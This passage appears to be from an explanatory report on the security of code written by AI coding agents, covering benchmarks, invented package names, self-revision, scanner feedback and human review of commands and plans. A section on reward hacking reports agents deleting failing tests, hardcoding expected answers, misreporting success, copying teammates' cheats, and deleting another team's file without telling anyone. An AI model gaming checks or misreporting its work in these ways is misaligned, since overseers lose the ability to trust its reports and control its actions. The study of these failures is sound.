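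This left 105 tasks from 41 projects in C and C++, languages in which small mistakes can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. Each agent started from the version before the flaw and was asked to make the change that had introduced it. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, delivered working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions were insecure or suspicious. This is roughly in line with the SusVibes result, although the languages, types of flaw and models are all different.

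SecureVibeBench also checks for flaws that the agent adds. An automatic scanner compares the code before and after the agent's change, and the benchmark labels the solution "suspicious" if there are any new warnings. Chen and colleagues checked 120 flagged pieces of code by hand and found that about half were false alarms, so the published secure pass rates may be slightly too low.

The study compares agents with people only through the scanner's results. The scanner flagged 4.9% of all solutions when Chen and colleagues compared them with the code before the change, but only 2.6% when they compared them with the human programmer's finished version. Some of the warnings therefore concerned patterns that the programmer's code also contained. Chen and colleagues conclude that people introduce fewer such problems but are not free of them. This evidence is weak because the scanner raised many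 false alarms and flagged few solutions.

### Why Veracode's results barely moved

Veracode, another company that sells security products, gives a model a small programming task that doesn't mention security, has it write the code once, and checks the result for a known type of flaw. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (summer 2026), the average security pass rate was 56% over 80 tasks, and only 30% for Java. The best of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Models built for programming did no better than general ones.

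Veracode's pass rate differs from the secure pass rate used for SusVibes because a solution doesn't have to pass functional tests. Veracode's *LLMs are getting smarter but not safer* (2026) reports that nearly all the code compiles, meaning that a computer can translate it into a runnable program, but code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. Veracode's 68% for GPT-5.5 is therefore compatible with Endor Labs' 24% for the same model.

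Veracode's average score had hardly changed since 2025 when its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put it at about 55%. In October the average rose to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The best score was only one percentage point higher than the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although Veracode (2026) presents it as a record that breaks "the previous high of 68%".

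The October gain was also mostly limited to one type of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares Veracode's July and October results for each type. The pass rate for weak encryption rose from 87% to 87.4%. For SQL injection, in which text typed by a visitor becomes part of a database command, it rose from 83% to 83.7%. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, it rose from 15% to 18%. These changes are too small to raise the average by six points, so most of the gain must have come from the fourth type, log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's records.

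Several differences could explain why Veracode's results stayed nearly flat while the SusVibes scores rose:

- Veracode's headline figure is an average that includes weak models, some of which still score between 44% and 50%. The SusVibes headlines follow the best agent. This can't be the whole explanation, because Veracode's best score has also barely moved.
- Veracode tests only four types of flaw. Models already avoid two of them in most tasks, and they rarely avoid cross-site scripting. The average stays much the same until models improve on the difficult types.
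- The SusVibes agents receive a general reminder about security, while Veracode's models receive none. Newer models may make better use of such a reminder.
- An agent can investigate the project. Fable 5.1 found the problem with the Home Assistant log by reading other files, which a model that writes its answer once has no chance to do.

The last difference probably matters most for one-shot runs, because newer agents are better at finding and using information in a large project. Nobody has tested this directly by giving a model the same tasks with and without the ability to explore. Until someone does, Veracode's figures are best read as a measure of the code models write by default, and SusVibes as a measure of what agents deliver when they can explore the project first.

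### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made code that other people publish in public collections called registries. Language models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. Because registries generally let anyone claim an unused name, an attacker can work out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them. Every program that lists that package as a requirement will then install the attacker's code.

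Endor Labs (2025) reported that 34% of the packages imported by AI agents did not exist and another 49% had known security flaws, leaving about one in five that were safe. These figures are a weak basis for estimating the current danger because they are a year old and come from a company that sells protection against unsafe packages. The rate for models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could be very different. The figures also describe individual packages, so they don't measure how many finished projects contain a nonexistent package.

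An agent that runs its own code will usually discover an invented package name because the installation fails. It can then choose a real package or write the function itself. If an attacker has already registered the name, however, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error, so the agent corrects only the harmless inventions. The malicious code may also run before the agent has delivered anything, with access to whatever files and passwords the agent can reach.

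Real packages with known security flaws also install without errors. They do what the agent expects, so the functional tests pass, and the delivered software contains the flaws even if every line the agent wrote is secure.

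## Whether automatic revision makes the code safer

One possible remedy for insecure code is to have the model revise it several times before anyone uses it, which is cheap and takes no human time. In experiments, the extra rounds have sometimes removed flaws and sometimes added them, depending largely on what information the model received between rounds.

### What different kinds of feedback can correct

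In each round, the model receives its latest code and some reason to change it, and returns a new version. Take the shop's deletion page, which works but never checks who is using it. Whether another round fixes this depends on the feedback:

- A *compiler* reports the places where it can't translate the code. This helps the model correct a misspelt name or a missing part, but the deletion page has no such error.
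- *Functional tests* pass, because the page deletes the right records, so they give the model nothing to fix.
- A *security scanner* searches the code for patterns known to be dangerous, without running it. It reports the type of flaw and the line, and the harness can pass this on directly or, as in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), have another model explain it first. Scanners are good at finding a database command built from a visitor's text, but they generally miss a login check that isn't there.
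- A *security test* would expose the hole and show the model what to fix, but somebody has to think of writing it.
- A *prompt* such as "improve this code" contains no information about the code. The model might notice the missing login check, or it might make the page faster.

Compilers, tests and scanners provide an *outside signal*, because their results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own code. A model revising its code from a prompt alone has to rely on the same judgement that missed the flaw.

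### Ten rounds guided only by a prompt

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested revision without outside feedback. They began with ten pieces of C and Java code for sensitive jobs, such as storing passwords and checking permissions, in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no flaws. GPT-4o revised each piece for ten rounds with no person involved, starting each round from its own previous version. The researchers did this with four kinds of prompt, producing 40 chains of revisions and 400 versions. They checked every version with scanners and by hand but never showed the model the results.

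The code had more flaws in later rounds of revision, with an average of 2.1 per version in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Shukla and colleagues don't give the counts behind that percentage, but the comparison must be with an early round because the original code had no known flaws.

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct flaws | Of these, critical |
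|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster code or less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Even when prompted to improve security, GPT-4o added nearly four flaws per program. It replaced standard encryption functions with its own, used outdated ciphers and added layers of checks that didn't fit together. About 27% of the rounds under these prompts made the code more secure, mostly early in the chain, but later rounds more than cancelled the gains.

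One chain of revisions began with a database program that kept visitors' input separate from its commands, which prevents SQL injection. The prompts were general requests to improve the code. In round 2, the model simplified the code and dropped the separation. By round 4, the program was building database commands by joining pieces of text.

The table adds up to 387 distinct flaws, but the averages imply about 1,850 across the 400 versions if "first rounds" means rounds 1 and 2. The two figures are consistent if Shukla and colleagues counted each flaw only once, even when it remained in later versions. In that case, each chain gained about ten flaws over ten rounds, and a typical flaw lasted nearly five rounds.

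The design could show harm much more easily than benefit, because code with no known flaws can't end up with fewer. First attempts by real agents leave far more to repair, since more than half of the best agents' working solutions on SusVibes in September were insecure. The prompts for new features also asked for additional code, so some of the 158 flaws probably came from the additions rather than from revision itself.

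### How requirements get lost between rounds

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. GPT-4o again revised each program for ten rounds under four kinds of prompt, producing 96 chains of revisions. At the end, 43.7% of the chains had more scanner warnings than at the start. The share was highest for prompts that asked for new features (52.8%) and lowest for those that asked for better security (28.6%). These group figures are only approximate, because the four groups were the same size and should average 43.7%, but they average 41.0%.

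Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to *specification drift*, the gradual loss of requirements that nobody has written down as fixed rules. A request usually names one goal, such as speed, but the model must also preserve everything else the code does. Many security requirements exist only as a few lines in the current version of the code. If the model removes those lines while pursuing that goal, the next round starts from code that no longer shows the requirement.

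Suppose the shop's deletion page did check for a login, and the owner asked for simpler code. The model might merge two functions and drop the check, and each change could look reasonable by itself. In the next round, the model would be working from a short, working page with no sign that a login was ever necessary.

Chen and colleagues describe three real examples:

- Asked to simplify some code, a model deleted the function that validated users' input.
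- Asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded errors.
- Asked to add a shortcut for administrators, it created a path that bypassed the permission check.

The scanner reported none of these changes, because removing a safeguard often leaves no suspicious pattern behind.

One experiment tests the explanation fairly directly by giving GPT-5-nano a list of the code's existing safeguards without enforcing it. The share of chains that ended with more serious scanner warnings fell from 11.5% to 2.5%. Listing the safeguards therefore seems to help even when the model is free to ignore them.

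### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved since. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in every model family it studied, the newest version produced working, secure code more often than the first. The figures from Shukla and colleagues are therefore a poor estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do over ten rounds. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with a 2026 model.

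Chen and colleagues tested three models from around 2025. Counting only serious scanner warnings, they found that 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These rates aren't comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which includes minor warnings. A language model reviewed the same chains and found that 42.5% to 52.5% of them ended with more reliability problems than they started with, such as unfinished functions and resources the program never released.

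The closest test with 2026 models measures code quality rather than security. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents write a program and then extend their own code several times as new requirements arrive. The 15 models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 77% of runs, more and more of the program's complexity ended up in a few overgrown functions. Instructions to write clean code improved the agents' initial code, but quality then declined at the same rate as without them.

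Shukla and colleagues found that more complex versions of the code tended to have more flaws (r = 0.64), though complex code isn't necessarily insecure. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of lines changed and the decline in security. The amount of rewriting may therefore matter less than how it changes the code's structure, but neither study tested this.

There is also evidence that a newer model can improve its own code without outside help. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had models write small Python programs, then criticise and rewrite them for up to five rounds. On 73 tasks from the benchmark RiskyPy, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 63.5%. Nearly half of its first attempts were insecure, so it had plenty to repair. With the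 older Qwen2.5-72B, the share fell from 34.7% to 25.6%, mainly because revision broke working programs.

### What a security scanner adds

Lunghi and colleagues also used a scanner to guide the revision. The table shows the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First attempt | Revised after self-criticism | Revised with a scanner |
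|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 52.5% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| SecEvalPlus | 31.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| BaxBench | 38.9% | 37.7% | 2.4% |

RiskyPy is the most favourable case for scanner feedback, because its designers chose tasks whose usual solutions trigger scanner warnings. Even there, the scanner improved on the model's self-criticism by less than three percentage points. A language model judged which programs were secure, which is hard even for people, as two experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs.

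On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the model had almost no feedback for fixing them. More rounds with the same scanner wouldn't have helped, because the rest had flaws that don't match a known pattern.

The collapse on BaxBench came from a warning that was wrong for the task. The tasks require web servers that accept connections from other machines, but scanners warn about the setting that allows this. During revision, the model changed the setting, and the tests could no longer reach the server. In another version of the experiment, the prompt included an instruction to follow a warning only if it didn't conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

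Scanner warnings are generally only a rough guide to whether code is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human-validated judgements of 1,080 pieces of model-written code. Semgrep matched those judgements 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%. Labelling every sample secure would have been as accurate as CodeQL, since 61% of the samples were secure.

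Some published improvements are much larger. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) gave the model feedback from a compiler, a scanner and a tool that explores the possible paths through a program, along with examples of earlier successful repairs. Flaws fell by 96% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and the share of programs with critical flaws fell from about 59% to 22% for CodeLlama-7B. Both are small, old models that make many simple mistakes, so a leading model would probably gain less.

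Such gains also depend on how researchers measure them. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, scanner guidance produced significantly more working programs without warnings, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two. A model can use a warning to change the code so that the scanner no longer flags it, without making the code safer.

### When passing tests is not enough

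Tests give clearer feedback than scanners, because a failed test usually points to a real fault in the code. But tests miss flaws they don't cover, as the SusVibes results showed. If the model keeps revising after all the tests pass, it can also break behavior they don't cover. For instance, if all the tests use well-formed input, the model can remove an input check without causing any test to fail.

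An agent can also repeat its misreading of the task in the tests it writes. The shop's agent might check its rule for spotting test customers by creating a customer with the address test@example.com, running the clean-up and confirming that the customer is gone. The test passes, but it doesn't check whether the script also deletes the real customer at Contest Prints, whose name contains "test". Even ten rounds of revision against this test would only make the script follow the agent's mistaken rule more closely.

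Tests that an agent writes for its own code still catch crashes and careless mistakes. They can catch a misunderstanding of the task only if the expected results come from another source, such as a person who knows the shop.

### Agents that satisfy the check without doing the task

An agent can also pass tests by *reward hacking*, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might delete a failing test or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass has repeated opportunities to do this.

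In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of misreported success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent had to update a project's tests after a feature was removed. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted that test and reported the update as complete.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat. Each model goes through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The scores differ greatly between models.

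| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this ranking mean little, because 25 scenarios are too few to give precise scores. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

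Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This is closer to an overeager action than to gaming a test. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents fake test results, and they apply to Gray Swan's scenarios rather than to everyday work.

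What an agent knows about how its work will be checked can affect whether it cheats as much as the choice of model does. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's successful cheat.

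Rejecting a cheat didn't solve the problem, because most agents copied one even when it was labeled "rejected". This complicates automatic revision, which often keeps failed attempts on record so the model can learn from them. If several agents share that record, a rejected cheat may become an example for the next agent.

### The same ten rounds with different checks

Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of running the same ten rounds of revision with GPT-5-nano. In some, software accepted a new version only if it passed a check. Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in those decisions, then compared the first and last versions for security problems that scanners tend to miss.

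| What stood between the rounds | Chains that ended with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
| The model's own criticism | 10.4% |
| A security scanner | 20.8% |
| Functional tests | 22.9% |
| A scanner and functional tests | 12.5% |
| Fixed constraints, a scanner and functional tests | 2.1% |

The *fixed constraints* in the last row are Chen and colleagues' remedy for drift. Before each round, software lists the safeguards in the current code, such as functions that validate input and lines that refuse access without permission. It adds general rules, such as keeping visitors' text separate in database commands. After the model makes its change, ordinary code checks that every important safeguard is still there. The new version must also pass the tests, add no scanner warnings and stay within a limit on the number of changed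 lines. If the model keeps failing, the old version stays in place.

Each group had 96 chains, so the percentages mean that 12 chains got worse with no check, 20 with a scanner and two with fixed constraints. The increase from 12 to 20 could be chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that a clean scan leads the model to attempt bolder rewrites, but they didn't test this. The drop from 12 to two is much harder to explain by chance.

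GPT-5-nano completed all of the requested revisions without the constraints, but only 77% with them. Some of the benefit may come from the rejected revisions, since code that doesn't change can't get worse. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the group with functional tests changed fewer lines in total and had the worst result.

The comparison also somewhat favours the constraints, because Claude Opus 4.5 was looking for missing safeguards and the constraints protect safeguards. The programs were short (25 to 392 lines) and GPT-5-nano is a small model, so the effect could be quite different on a large project with a leading agent.

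Every group went through ten rounds, but the share of chains that got worse ranged from 2.1% to 22.9%. The number of rounds matters less than whether the code is independently checked between them, provided the check covers the requirement at stake. Functional tests and scanners are independent of the model, but they didn't protect safeguards they couldn't detect. Self-criticism can sometimes help without an outside check, as it did for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, but it didn't help the same model on the other two benchmarks.

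Fixed constraints mainly preserve safeguards that the code already has. All the programs in Chen and colleagues' experiment started with their safeguards in place. The shop's deletion page never had a login check, so the software would have had no login requirement to enforce unless one of its general rules included one.

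## What human review catches and what it misses

A reviewer who knows the shop the code is for can add a requirement that no scanner or test contains, such as allowing only the owner to open the deletion page. This depends on what the reviewer sees and how closely they look. In an experiment with 1,053 people, about six out of seven approved a plainly dangerous command.

### Commands, plans and finished code

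A person can step in before each command, before the work starts, or after the agent has finished.

| What the person reviews | A mistake in the shop it could catch | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Each command before it runs | A script that deletes orders from the live database | Security flaws in code that does no damage during the run |
| The plan before work starts | The rule that "test" in an email address means a test customer | Mistakes the agent makes while following a good plan |
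| The finished code before use | The missing login check on the deletion page | Damage that happened during the run |

Plan review can help against all three kinds of harm, but only where the plan mentions the problem. An owner who reads "delete all customers whose address contains 'test'" might remember that this would match Contest Prints, ask for a backup and add that nobody else may use the new page. A plan would probably have left out the details behind the worst accidents. It might have said only "compare the two database structures" for the database that Prisma emptied, and "replace the old copy" for the 48,218 deleted files.

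A reviewer who approves commands sees those details, though often in a form that takes expertise to understand. Of the three kinds of review, only this one happens just before a command would do damage. Reading the finished code happens too late to prevent that damage, but it is the best chance to find a flaw that an attacker could use months later.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

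Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on command approval. It compares permission prompts with auto mode, in which software checks each command and blocks those that look harmful. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

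Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the other numbers can be calculated from those figures.

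| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

As a second check after auto mode, people would have caught only six of the 116 commands that it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

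Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%. The rate for auto mode stayed the same. The testers' decline is often called *approval fatigue*, because after dozens of harmless prompts people approve the next one out of habit.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, since those who get through 50 prompts may read faster and less carefully than those who see only ten. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

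### How far the result carries

With so many testers, chance has little effect on the overall figure, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear how well the figure describes developers doing their own work.

A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. The developer also knows which folders and servers matter. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also describes the commands as clearly dangerous rather than subtle.

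Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It built the check, ran the comparison, and published the figures on 7 August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers a week later. The comparison includes only dangerous commands, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore means little without the rate of false alarms.

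None of these objections makes 13.6% look like a good result. Even if developers on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half. In the earlier example of a 50-decision run, catching 14% of errors barely raised the success rate.

The experiment, however, measured what people do when prompts keep interrupting another task. It did not test careful review, such as a developer stopping at a single command to check which database it will reach and look for a backup. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, because it still recommends that users themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

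A careful reviewer would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion described earlier, but a person answering their sixtieth approval prompt of the day might well have allowed it.

### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for single commands.

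The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In Anthropic's earlier sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so a reviewer who rejected exactly those would still approve more than 99%. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

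The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but not every rejection means the user found a mistake. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. A plan is easier to review than the fortieth request to run a shell command because it arrives once, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about.

Many users bypass approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns them off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or a similar language, even though a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can.

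Permission prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall if the testers' 13.6% applied to sessions that start with prompts on, and if dangerous commands were equally common in sessions that start with prompts off. The true figure could be lower because the standing rules remove more prompts.

Watching an agent work does not replace approving its commands before they run. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025, *Sharp Tools*) observed 19 Microsoft developers in early 2025 as they used Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on open-source projects they had contributed to. The developers followed the agent's work live after 84% of their requests. Even so, one lost a test log while reading it because the agent started new tests that nobody had requested. Another had to abandon a task after a long series of commands corrupted the project's environment.

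The second developer also described watching the agent go down a wrong path without stopping it: "I am scared it will break something, and so I will wait". Interrupting a series of commands partway through is also risky, which is a reason to do the review before the series starts.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was. A 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

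Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. There would be about six serious cases among the flagged manual sessions and about seven among the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the rate was much lower in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its system flagged.

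Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous, and then more harm would occur in manual sessions even if the approval prompts helped. Early users of auto mode may also have been more experienced. Without random assignment, the gap of 3.9 percentage points could come from the users, the tasks, the flagging or the check.

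In the data, serious damage that nobody had asked for occurred even in sessions where users were approving commands.

### When plan review helps and when it hurts

An agent often lacks knowledge that its user has but never thought to mention. In the bug fixes that Zhou and colleagues analysed, nearly half of all runs failed mainly because the agent had misjudged the requirements or the plan. Reviewing the plan gives the user a chance to correct such mistakes before the agent writes code based on them.

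People seem to find it easier to state a requirement after seeing a proposal that doesn't meet it. Among the developers Kumar and colleagues observed, 49% of requests for new code included knowledge that the agent couldn't have found in the task description or the project's output, compared with 65% of requests for corrections. For the 12 developers with managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. If the agent proposes a plan first, developers can supply this knowledge before it writes any code.

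The developers who shared such knowledge resolved 14 of 22 tasks, compared with two of seven for those who didn't. The numbers are small, and the developers who had the most to share probably also knew their projects best.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a controlled study, tested whether people improve an AI assistant's plans for everyday tasks. Overall, involving users lowered the quality of the plans, especially when the original plan was perfect. In one task with a perfect original plan, the assistant also carried out the work significantly less well when users were involved in planning. Involving users improved the plan in one task where the original contained an error.

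Both effects make sense together. A reviewer can repair a flawed plan but can also spoil a sound one. If a share q of plans are flawed, and reviewers repair a share f of the flawed plans and spoil a share b of the sound ones, review raises the share of sound plans only when

q × f > (1 − q) × b.

Suppose reviewers spoil 5% of sound plans. If 47% of plans are flawed, roughly as in the bug fixes, review helps if reviewers repair at least 6% of the flawed ones. If only 5% of plans are flawed, they have to repair 95% of those to offset the sound plans they spoil. Plan review therefore becomes harder to justify as agents get better at planning, unless users intervene only when they have information the agent lacks.

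The formula gives all flaws equal weight, although some do more harm than others. It may be worth spoiling a few good plans for a web page to stop one plan that would delete customers' orders.

Agents can make a reviewer's mistakes worse by agreeing too easily. One developer in *Sharp Tools* complained that the agent would undo a change whenever it was told the change was wrong. Another avoided this by asking questions instead of giving orders, such as whether a change could have negative consequences. That developer solved the task and also found related problems in the code. This was a single case with an old model, but asking takes little effort and leaves a sound plan intact if the worry is unfounded.

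*Plan-Then-Execute* did not involve programming, and its users weren't experts correcting work in their own field. A developer reviewing a plan for a familiar project might do better, but no controlled study seems to have tested this.

### Faults that people notice in code

Reviewers are fairly good at noticing when finished code doesn't do what they wanted. In *Sharp Tools*, 52% of the developers' requests for code changes asked the agent to correct something it had already written. The developers rejected only 10% of changes outright and usually preferred to repair them.

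After the agent changed code, the developers looked at the changed lines 67% of the time and at the agent's written explanation 31% of the time. The developers were professionals who knew a researcher was recording them, so people working alone may well read less.

A fault is easier to report when it produces an error message. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) examined web applications that developers built with coding agents and corrected until they passed validation. Projects needed between 0.33 and 3.33 rounds of correction on average. Developers could forward any error message the application produced, but if a button did nothing, they first had to investigate what was happening behind the page.

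Corrections in that study rarely introduced new errors, whereas the ten rounds of unsupervised revision gradually removed safeguards. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the developers made only a few corrections, each aimed at a specific fault. The study also classified errors by the application's functions, so a lost login check might not have shown up.

A security flaw is even less visible than a button that does nothing, so a reviewer will notice it only by considering how someone might attack the program.

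### Why reviewers overlook security flaws

Early research raised the worry that AI help makes people less careful about security. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) summarises two experiments from the years when assistants mostly completed code for a programmer. In 2022, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than people without one. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, but their tasks used low-level operations in C, so the result may not apply to other kinds of programming.

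Perry and colleagues also found that participants with an assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) concludes from this that if the person doesn't ask for security, users get whatever the model produces by default. That applies even more to an agent, which writes whole features while the person looks on.

Neither experiment tested how well people review an agent's code. In a more recent study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers worked with AI assistants on code that had security problems nobody had pointed out. Only two caught any. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

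One of the two developers immediately noticed that a page for updating user profiles identified the user by a number in the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing that number. The developer found this flaw, which is similar to the one in the shop's deletion page, by asking who was allowed to use the feature.

After finishing a fix, the other developer asked the AI whether there were any further security concerns. The AI pointed out the risk of attacks that overload a server with traffic, which the developer hadn't considered.

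Two out of 14 is about 14%, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. It is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment only by coincidence, since one figure is about dangerous commands and the other is about flaws in code. Both come from people who were doing another task and hadn't been told to look for danger. A security specialist with a checklist would presumably find more, but we can't tell from these sessions how much more.

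### The closest comparison with one-shot work

Kumar and colleagues come closest to comparing delegating a task all at once with supervising it in stages. Developers who gave the agent the whole task description and asked for a solution succeeded on 38% of their tasks. Those who split the work into smaller steps and checked each result before requesting the next succeeded on 83%.

In the first approach, which the researchers call a "one-shot strategy", developers still watched the agent, read its changes and sent an average of seven requests per task, compared with 11 for those who worked in steps. The study therefore compares less supervision with more, and a true one-shot run could have done worse than 38%.

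The gap is large, but there are several reasons not to treat it as the effect of supervision:

- The developers chose their own approach. One said that he or she delegated self-contained tasks in full and guided the agent through those that touched many parts of the project. If others did the same, the stepwise group had the harder tasks, and the real advantage may be larger than it looks.
- Those who worked in steps also read more of the existing code and gave the agent more of their own knowledge. They may have been more committed or known their projects better.
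- The developers attempted 33 tasks, and four of these didn't count because they were dropped for outside reasons. Both percentages therefore come from small groups.
- A task counted as solved if the developer was satisfied with the code. Nobody ran hidden functional or security tests.

Some of the success also came from developers doing the work themselves. Those who wrote part of the code by hand solved 11 of 14 tasks, while those who wrote none solved 5 of 15. Testing by hand made no visible difference. Developers who did it solved 10 of 19 tasks, and those who didn't solved 6 of 10. This may be because people test most when something is already going wrong.

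The ten tasks where developers asked for no corrections come closest to showing how agents perform without review. The developers were satisfied with three of them. When they did ask for corrections, 13 of 19 tasks succeeded, based on the published percentages. But some of the failures among the first ten may have happened because the developer gave up early instead of asking for corrections.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 17 whole projects in Zero2Repo without help, so the 38% result is weak evidence of what one attempt achieves today. The advantage of working in steps may have shrunk as agents improved, or it may now appear on larger tasks instead.

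No published trial appears to compare unreviewed runs with supervised iteration on the same complex tasks. In a convincing trial, researchers would give the same agent the same tasks, randomly choose which runs a person supervises, check every result with hidden functional and security tests, and inspect the machine for damage. They would also need a third group of runs with as many extra rounds as the supervised runs but no person involved, because any benefit could otherwise come from the extra revision alone.

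### What review costs

Careful review takes skilled people's time. Haynes estimates the cost for the September test in which Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 156 working solutions to the SusVibes tasks. To find the 67 secure ones, someone would have to read all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that comes to

156 × 0.5 × $100 = $7,800.

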